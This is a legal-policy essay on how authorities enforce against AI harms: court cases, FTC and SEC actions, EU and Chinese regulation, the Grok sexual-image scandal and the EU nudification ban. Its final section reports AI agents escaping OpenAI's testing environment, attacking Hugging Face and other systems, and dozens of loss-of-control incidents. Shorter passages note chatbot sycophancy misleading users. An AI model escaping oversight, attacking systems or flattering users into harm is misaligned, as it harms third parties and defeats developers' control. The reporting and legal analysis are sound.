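Sometimes a law fits the harm but another law blocks the claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over Facebook's algorithm, which had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks. The court did not decide whether the algorithm had caused any harm. The case is some of the better evidence in the study that enforcement follows existing crime categories rather than severity, because the alleged harm was very serious and a statutory protection still ended the case. A chatbot generates its own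 text, so its maker may have a weaker argument for the same protection.

The data support Yu and Hutson's conclusion as it applies to which disputes come before a judge. They are much weaker evidence about who wins, because they count disputes by topic rather than by outcome.

Incident databases also have gaps because they depend heavily on news reports, which tend to cover events that are sudden, strange or embarrassing to a famous company. Ruth, the baker whose chatbot flattered her into a bad lease, would not appear in one because nobody reported what happened to her. If neither the courts nor the press notice sycophancy, comparing the two records will not show that it is missing.

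Databases can also record enforcement as if it were harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One of its entries, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), records the announcement of a campaign by China's internet regulator, with a summary written by AI. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) records an earlier crackdown. Both entries involved real misconduct, but the news they recorded was the enforcement. A lawsuit can put a harm into a database in the same way. The more authorities pursue a kind of behaviour, the more incidents of that kind the databases will contain, which makes enforcement look better matched to harm than it is.

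### What happened after 1,060 incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with incidents and examines what came of each one. Its 1,060 incidents come from the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection covering AI, algorithms and automation.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
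| Legal action begun | 176 | 17% |
| Penalty or similar consequence | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 11% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

Regulators and other government bodies were responsible for 101 of the 114 penalties. They began legal action in only 23 incidents, presumably because many can fine a company without suing it. Affected users began legal action in 84 incidents and rarely got a quick answer. According to Xiao and colleagues, cases that regulators start are far more likely to have concrete consequences, and penalties tend to come when an AI system has broken an existing law, such as one on privacy, intellectual property or safety.

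It's less clear whether a penalty in 11% of incidents is low, because some incidents broke no law, some did little harm, and there is no comparable figure for cars or medicines. The true rate for all AI harms is probably lower than 11%, because the repository overrepresents prominent cases, which regulators are more likely to pursue. Compensation may be more common than 6%, since companies often settle privately.

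The counts in the rare categories also depend on how accurately GPT-4 Turbo labelled the full set of incidents. On a sample of 200, its labels for the response matched those of human coders 87% of the time. If it wrongly labelled 3% of the incidents without compensation as having it, about 30 of the 65 compensation labels would be mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues did not grade the incidents by severity, so their figures can't show whether the worst ones drew the most penalties. A study that did grade them could test the claim in the title directly. It would sort incidents by severity and by whether a law clearly covered the behaviour, then compare the share of each group that led to a case. If enforcement follows legal categories, then

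P(case | minor harm, clear law) > P(case | severe harm, no clear law),

where P stands for the probability that a case follows. The strongest version of the claim also requires severity to make no difference among incidents that a law does cover. The first prediction seems likely to hold. The second seems likely to fail, given how quickly Florida's attorney general went after OpenAI following a fatal shooting.

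### What regulators pursue

The FTC's AI cases mostly concern AI washing, in which a business makes false or exaggerated claims about what its AI does. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 such cases between 2024 and May 2026. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so either the two sources use different definitions or one of them is wrong. Either count is small for a national regulator. Seven of the last eight cases on DLA Piper's list concern claims made to other businesses. The typical victim was a company that had paid for AI that did less than the seller promised or didn't exist.

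The choice of cases is partly political. After an executive order on AI, the FTC took what Holland & Knight (2026) call a "dual approach." It has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but continues to pursue false statements about them. In December 2025 it reopened a settled matter involving Rytr, an AI writing company, and vacated its order. The FTC chose to use less of its power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which Congress had not narrowed, so the available law can't fully explain why AI washing dominates the list.

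The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, brings cases over similar statements that companies make to investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had allegedly advertised AI-driven services they could not provide. Quinn Emanuel's *The first real test* treats these and later cases as old fraud principles applied to a new industry. The sums are small for a securities regulator. Compliance Week reported nearly $524,000 in penalties against the owner of Rimar Capital and a board member of its holding company. The SEC is also bringing fewer cases overall. According to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), it brought 456 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, reportedly the fewest in about 20 years.

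Private investors are moving the other way. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions in those six months, while Alston & Bird (2026) cite a count of 18. Not all 15 are about AI washing. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) classes seven as relating to AI development and five to data centres.

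European regulators have mostly dealt with chatbot makers through data protection law. Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported in December 2024. Only one of the authority's allegations, that OpenAI lacked age checks, has much to do with what ChatGPT says to people. The others were that OpenAI had trained its models without a legal basis, given people inadequate privacy information, and failed to report a data breach or run a publicity campaign that the authority had ordered.

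On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether any of this was true. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that EU law gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority where a company has its main European base. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, so the court held that the case should have gone to the Irish authority. Neither severity nor the legal category of the offence played a part in the ruling.

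That had been the only final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Italy separately fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot. But counting fines understates what the regulators achieved, because it leaves out the changes they obtained by other means. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. Ireland's authority went to court in August 2024 to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Meta paused similar plans for nearly a year under pressure from the same authority.

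China's record differs because the country has binding rules written for AI. Providers must register large models, and since September 2025 AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a two-part enforcement campaign in April 2026. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (Wang, 2026) gives the results of the first part, and *China cracks down on AI misuse* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the results of the second.

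| Enforcer | Legal ground | Behaviour | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: FTC | Ban on deceptive practices | False or unsupported claims about AI products | 13 cases from 2024 to May 2026, on the lower count; orders and some refunds |
| US: SEC | Securities fraud | False claims to investors about using AI | Settlements and penalties since March 2024 |
| US: private investors | Securities law | Statements about AI development, data centres and other AI matters | 15 class actions in the first half of 2026 |
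| Italy: data protection authority | Data protection | OpenAI's training, privacy notices, age checks and breach reporting | €15 million fine; court annulled it in March 2026; file passes to Ireland |
| Italy: data protection authority | Data protection | DeepSeek's failure to engage with EU requirements | Ban, still in force in March 2026 |
| Ireland: data protection authority | Data protection | Training on users' public posts | X stopped; Meta paused, then resumed with new safeguards |
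| China: internet regulator, first phase | Registration, safety review and labelling rules | Unregistered models, weak filters, poisoned data, missing labels | Over 14,000 AI products removed, 6 million items deleted, 26,000 accounts blocked |
| China: internet regulator, second phase | Content rules | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors | 5.61 million items removed; action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps |

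The Chinese totals are not comparable with the American ones, since a deleted post and a lawsuit are different units. The Chinese totals also depend as much on the regulator's effort as on the amount of misconduct. In a similar campaign a year earlier, the regulator had dealt with about 3,500 AI products by June, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The 14,000 in 2026 therefore doesn't show that AI products had become four times as harmful.

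The kinds of behaviour are more informative. The regulator's notice, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), gives examples of seven violations. The first is the use of AI to make crude parodies of literary classics such as *Journey to the West*, which would surely not come first if the list were ordered by severity. Others include fake disaster footage, AI-generated presenters who mislead elderly shoppers, and disturbing cartoons of children. But the notice also covers software that runs large numbers of fake accounts posing as ordinary people, a form of persuasion at scale with no obvious counterpart in the American records above. Sycophancy is not among the seven violations. Officials tend to enforce the rules their government has made, whether the harms are small or large.

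### Measuring severity

None of these counts measures severity. A patent dispute and a wrongful death suit can each produce one court opinion, and a tasteless image and a fatal crash may each be one entry in an incident database.

Possible measures of a harm's severity include the number of people affected, deaths or lost years of healthy life, financial loss, and whether the damage can be undone. A panel of experts could also rank harms. The EU's AI Act instead uses a threshold. It classes an incident as "serious" if it leads to any of several outcomes, including death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A threshold is easier to apply than a ranking, but it doesn't show which of two serious incidents is worse.

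Incidents can rank very differently depending on how severity is measured. Suppose, hypothetically, that one chatbot contributes to a single death and another leaks the private conversations of 100,000 people. The leak is far worse if severity is measured by the number of people affected, but it doesn't count at all if severity is measured by deaths. Combining the two measures requires a judgment about how bad one person's leaked conversations are compared with a death, and enforcement data can't settle that. If they are one ten-thousandth as bad, the whole leak equals ten deaths. If they are one millionth as bad, it equals a tenth of a death.

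The records support the claim in the title fairly well if severity is measured by the number of people affected. Recommendation algorithms determine what a large part of humanity sees each day, yet they account for 23 of the 342 opinions, and companies regularly defend such cases with Section 230. Data protection is the main exception. A company that trains a model on everyone's posts does the same thing to everyone, so one regulator can act for millions of people without proving what happened to each. This is why the European cases involved very widespread conduct, although it's debatable how much the conduct hurt any one person.

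The claim looks weakest for deaths, because every legal system has old and well-developed rules on causing death, so there is usually at least a possible legal basis for a case. Megan Garcia sued the company Character AI for negligence after her son became attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. The harmful-conduct category is small, but that could mean that people have blamed AI for few deaths so far. Testing the claim requires knowing what proportion of such deaths lead to a case, and the available records can't show this because a lawsuit is often how a death comes to public attention.

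American regulators have concentrated on losses that someone can repay. The FTC often seeks refunds, which can compensate a business that bought useless software. By contrast, the Irish action against X involved a harm that is hard to reverse, because a person's data is difficult to remove from a model after training. That may be why the authority used an urgent procedure instead of waiting to impose a fine. Courts in many countries grant emergency orders more readily when later compensation would not repair the harm, so the law already gives some weight to reversibility, at least in deciding how fast to act.

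Private lawyers follow the size of the financial loss closely, and class action filings are good evidence of this. The 15 AI-related class actions made up 13% of the main group of filings that Cornerstone Research tracks but 73% of the alleged losses, or $385 billion. That figure comes from falls in share prices, which have many causes, and it overstates the harm to investors as a group because anyone who sold at the inflated price gained what the buyer lost.

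An expert panel ranking AI harms by severity can include harms that have not happened yet. Many AI researchers would put some of these near the top, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control. Court cases will almost always match such a ranking poorly. As Yu and Hutson note, a negligence claim typically requires an actual injury, so a near miss rarely becomes a case, however bad it could have been. A regulator can act earlier if its statute allows it. The FTC does not have to wait for an injury, and China's regulator can remove an unregistered model that has not hurt anyone.

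## Sexual images, fraud and impersonation

Authorities find it easiest to act when someone uses AI to commit an existing crime. Possessing sexual images of children, tricking people out of money and posing as a government official were illegal long before generative AI. Legislators have still had to amend some of these laws, usually to make clear that they cover fake images and voices.

### Sexual images

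In Britain, the offence of making or distributing indecent images of children hardly needed to change to cover AI. Parliament extended it to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, when people could already fake such pictures on home computers, and the wording applies equally to AI-generated images. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for crimes that included using AI to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold.

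The First Amendment also limits what American prosecutors can charge. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that it does not protect child pornography, largely because producing it involves abusing a child. That reasoning is weaker for an AI image of a child who doesn't exist. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban that covered wholly computer-generated images. Congress then passed narrower offences, one of which covers obscene images of imaginary children. But in February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI images of minors, because a 1969 precedent protects people who keep obscene material at home. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand.

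The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

For adults, the older offence is sharing someone's intimate pictures without consent, often called revenge porn. Many of the statutes assumed a genuine photograph, so a fake one could fall outside them. In US federal law, the Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, covers fakes too. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* explains that the Act immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish a nonconsensual intimate image, whether authentic or synthetic. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a flurry of federal prosecutions by July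 2026, but cites another report that raises doubts about some of the cases.

Platforms had an extra year to prepare. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) has opened a website where victims can report platforms that don't comply. Because the Act allows penalties for a first violation, the FTC avoids the usual limits on its power to fine.

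The FTC also wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them that they appeared to be violating the Act because they gave victims no way to request removal. That violation is oddly minor compared with making fake nudes of people without their consent. But the Act covers publishing and hosting images, not supplying the software that makes them, so the missing removal process was probably the easiest violation to prove. The FTC noted in the letters that these warnings were not a formal finding.

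### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud law needed the least change. US wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences over the phone or the internet. Existing law was enough to convict David Anthony Sanchez, who cloned a streamer's voice, and it covers faked faces too. In a clear case of fraud in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The difficulty for police in such cases is finding the thieves, who may be in another country.

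Regulators have therefore started to look at the companies that carry the scams. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram have generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Commission provisionally concluded that Meta did too little. It says Meta failed to properly assess, among other tactics, the use of AI to fake public figures who claim to have profited from an investment. The advertisement and impression totals cover all scam advertisements, so they don't show how much of the fraud depends on AI. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

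In the United States, posing as a federal official to obtain something of value has long been a crime. Since 2024, an FTC rule has let the agency seek penalties from people who impersonate government bodies or businesses. Newsroom America reported in September 2026 that the FTC was considering whether to update that rule, or take other action, over advertising systems that may help impersonation scams spread.

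Impersonating a candidate can be harder to punish, even when the culprit is known. The robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached thousands of New Hampshire voters two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, and suggested that anyone who voted in it could not vote in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the existing law on automated calls. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

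Kramer was fined for disguising the number the calls came from, so he would have broken the same rule if he had hired a human impressionist.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, since the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate, since his name was not on the ballot. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the public about AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Jurors don't give reasons, but Kramer had admitted the main facts, so the verdict probably depended on his intent or on whether the calls met the definitions of the offences. A regulator had more success with a narrow rule about phone numbers than prosecutors had with charges that described the actual harm.

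### Grok, from the first reports to the lawsuits

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that X gave all its users Grok's image generation and editing tools in December 2025. People soon found that Grok would undress women and children in photographs on request. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* dates the first reports of this to late 2025. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, was among the first authorities to respond (Ofcom, 2026), and others followed within weeks.

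| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and asks for an explanation | Ofcom |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | Ofcom |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation into sexual images made with Grok | Bloomberg Government |
| 23 January | 35 attorneys general write to xAI to demand stronger action | Bloomberg Government |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | Ofcom |
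| 3 February | The UK's privacy regulator opens an investigation of X and xAI | Ofcom |
| 6 February | Creating such an image, or asking someone to create one, becomes unlawful in the UK | Ofcom |

Malaysia and Indonesia went further and announced temporary bans. Grok then limited image generation to paying users, which, Virginia's lawyers later argued, "simply made that generation profitable". X announced further restrictions in January, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that Grok still hosted explicit material.

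Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample of 20,000 images, counting sexualised pictures that appeared to show children. Some of these may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, so "at least" is too strong, but even if most did not, the number that did would still be very large.

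The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. X is the first kind, so Ofcom could investigate whether the platform had done enough to stop illegal images from spreading. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's standalone app and website. Someone could use the same model to make the same picture in either place, and the harm to the person shown would be just as severe.

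Even the investigation of X has been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding. That month, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography meant for adults, but dropped that part without ruling on it after X fixed the fault. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

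American authorities had to decide whether to pursue users or the company. Police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt. The company would prefer that enforcement stop with users. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July over abuse images he had allegedly made with Grok, while other people were suing xAI on the theory that the company was responsible. xAI, which is now SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the Associated Press that people who try to make such material should face prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law".

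On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued the company, X and other Musk businesses. Both states relied on consumer-protection law, and neither charged anyone with a sexual offence. Virginia mainly argues that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, and it wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The total would be trivial for companies of this size if the court counts each misleading announcement as one violation, but could be very large if it counts each affected consumer.

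Virginia has unusually good evidence of what the companies intended. In most cases about a model's behaviour, lawyers have to obtain internal documents to learn what the developer chose and why, but here the developer had put much of it online. Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. The companies also advertised a "spicy mode".

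### Why authorities moved quickly

The people in the photographs could recognise themselves, and anyone who saw the pictures could tell what Grok had done, but that probably wasn't enough on its own to prompt enforcement. Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced of a false mathematical theory, is just as easy to identify and has a written record, but anyone who reads it has to decide at what point encouragement became harmful. An official who sees a sexual image of a child doesn't have to make that judgement. Acting also carries almost no political risk, because hardly anyone defends the images. The Take It Down Act had strong support from both parties in a Congress that agrees on little else about technology.

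Free speech law allows enforcement in the clearest cases, since people have no right to publish abuse images of real children. It gives states much less room to ban the tools used to make sexual images. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology in 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt, has no sympathy for Musk or for nudify apps, but he argues that the law is far too broad and pretty clearly unconstitutional.

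These cases started quickly but have been slow to finish. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding, so its investigation of Grok could easily continue into 2028. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or better enforcement of the ones it has. She points out that if regulators can't enforce the law over child abuse images, there is little reason to expect more from them on content that people disagree about.

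The fast early response doesn't show that authorities ignore severity, because an authority that cared only about severity would also have acted fast. Sexual abuse images can do serious and lasting harm, and in January 2026 they were spreading to a huge audience. The standalone Grok app is better evidence that enforcement follows existing crime categories. The harm was the same as on X and only the legal coverage differed, yet Ofcom investigated X and could not investigate the app. Over time, though, severe harm can lead legislators to change the law, as the EU did within a year.

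### The EU ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, the list has included AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. It has also included systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

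When the Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, it did not include the ban, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. The Council, which represents national governments, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament put forward its own version. They had reached a provisional deal by early May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong process, since the AI Act already has a procedure for reviewing Article 5.

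The same regulation delayed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. Legislators said the technical standards were not ready. They may well be right, but protection is also easier to delay when the people it covers don't know they need it. The victims of Grok's sexual images could see the pictures, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system will usually never learn that it made a mistake.

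A company that supplies an AI system breaks the new rule in either of two situations. One is that the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, as with a nudify app. The other applies to general-purpose tools such as Grok, and it has two parts, both of which an authority must establish:

- The system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
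- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A single bad image that nobody can produce again would not meet the first part. To decide whether the second is met, an authority would compare the company's precautions with the state of the art. The European Union lists examples of precautions in the recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, including training a model to refuse requests, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. A business that uses an AI system breaks the rule only if its purpose is to make the material.

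Under this wording, an authority avoids the problem of proving that someone at the company wanted the images or knew about them. It only has to prove that the company could have foreseen them and did too little. It also doesn't have to prove significant harm, which the AI Act's older ban on manipulative systems requires.

For adults, the recitals exclude from the ban realistic, partially nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. In the scandal that led to the ban, many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis, and a good number of those pictures would presumably fall outside the ban.

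The Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban against Grok, and its powers cover both the standalone app and the version inside X. Article 99(3) of the AI Act governs the fines. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

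## AI agents that break into computers

Fraudsters and people who make abuse images use AI as a tool, so the police can look for the person behind the crime. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, can do damage that no person asked for. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that about 700 agents made roughly 17,600 hostile moves over two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

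That account comes from California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. A loss-of-control incident occurs when an agent acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer doesn't stop it in time. Bonta doesn't show how many of these incidents affected anyone outside OpenAI, and he complains that the company refused to give details of them all. The ones he describes include attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases holding health information.

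These incidents are a hard test for the claim that enforcement follows existing crime categories rather than severity. Experts would probably rank them near the top for severity, and a state sued within four months of the attack. But they are severe mostly because of what could happen next. The attack itself was on computers, mostly belonging to one company. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that Bonta warned at a press conference that AI agents could hack into the power grid.

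### California's two claims

The caption of the complaint cites two laws that are much older than AI agents. California's Unfair Competition Law, which dates to the 1930s, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wrote the other, public nuisance, into its Civil Code in the 1870s.

The state can win by showing that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the facts in the complaint best fit "fraudulent". A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that OpenAI never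 put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A judge can compare a written promise with what the company did without having to decide how safe an AI model should be.

The unfairness claim is more contentious. Bonta objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it trains and experiments with them. But testing without safeguards is often good practice, because a developer can't find out how dangerous a model is if it refuses every dangerous request. The better question for a court is whether the test environment was secure enough to contain a model without safeguards. Bonta says OpenAI knew it wasn't and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a phrase that Johnson (2026) also highlights in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

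Under the unlawful route of California's Unfair Competition Law, a business that breaks almost any other law also commits unfair competition. Here, the business could have violated the state's computer-crime statute or created a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law therefore covers an unusually wide range of conduct, but the unlawful route still requires another law that fits. The other two routes don't require one, which helps a state that has no rule against losing control of an agent.

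For public nuisance, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons". Bonta argues in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But the Hugging Face attack ended in July, and a court can't order a company to end something that is already over, so the state has to argue that the danger continues. It has some evidence for this, because OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks, and the company resumed training its most capable models on 1 October after pausing on 25 September. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that OpenAI published research in which more capable models were harder to supervise.

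Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That helps Bonta, who can point out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But the paint was already in homes and had poisoned children, whereas much of the danger from OpenAI's agents is harm that might happen. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law was a poor way to regulate products. OpenAI's lawyers will surely cite that ruling, though California courts don't have to follow it.

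### What the state could win

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, to end the nuisance and to give up profits from the conduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, for each violation. As in Virginia's suit over Grok, the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
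| --- | --- | --- |
| A loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| A hostile move against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A Californian misled about safety | 1 million (invented figure) | $5 billion |

The last row is plausible because in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting violations by the number of misleading communications. Under that approach, OpenAI could owe far more for describing its testing as safe than for the attack. The penalty would grow with the number of people the claim reached and have little to do with how much damage the agents did, so the legal category would matter more than severity. The order to change practices would probably benefit the public more than any of these sums, since it could prevent the next incident.

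OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which Bonta disputes. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company as part of what the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as a formal investigation, and he says he received little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

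That other labs have the same problem is a weak defence in court, but it is relevant to whether enforcement follows severity. If every lab's agents are about equally hard to control, and severity alone decided who gets sued, California would have sued the others too. OpenAI differed in having an outside victim whose name was widely known, but there are other possible reasons it was the one sued. Bonta's office had negotiated safety commitments from OpenAI during the company's 2025 restructuring, and at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over how ChatGPT treats its users. Bonta may also have started with the worst case.

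### Using the hacking law itself

Breaking into someone's computer is already a crime, but California's caption doesn't cite the state's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under that statute in a San Francisco court on 29 September. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) covered the filing, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the legal theory. LASST says OpenAI broke the statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

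Legislators wrote section 502 with human hackers in mind, and a human hacker nearly always knows that he is hacking. OpenAI says it didn't know. A California law in force since January 2026, one of the few written for exactly this situation, bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI can't use that defence. But LASST still has to show that somebody at OpenAI knew, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges somebody did.

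Bonta says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. If employees ignored them, the company arguably knew that its agents were loose, but if they missed them, it was only careless, which isn't enough under section 502. Bonta doesn't have to say which happened because his two claims depend on a different kind of knowledge. For nuisance, following the lead paint case, he needs to show that OpenAI knew its testing was hazardous, not that anyone was aware of an attack on a particular day in July.

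A second difficulty for LASST is that Section 502 gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's servers. It could bring a claim through the Unfair Competition Law instead, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property, a requirement that doesn't apply to the attorney general. The law that describes the attack most accurately may well prove less useful than two vaguer ones because of who can bring a case and what they have to prove.

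### The FTC and the European Commission

Federal and European authorities have responded to the incidents as product regulators. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the FTC had demanded information from both companies. The subpoenas don't mean that the FTC has decided anyone broke the law. But the agency had been cutting back on cases about what AI products can do, so its action suggests that a sufficiently alarming event can change an enforcer's priorities even when the law stays the same.

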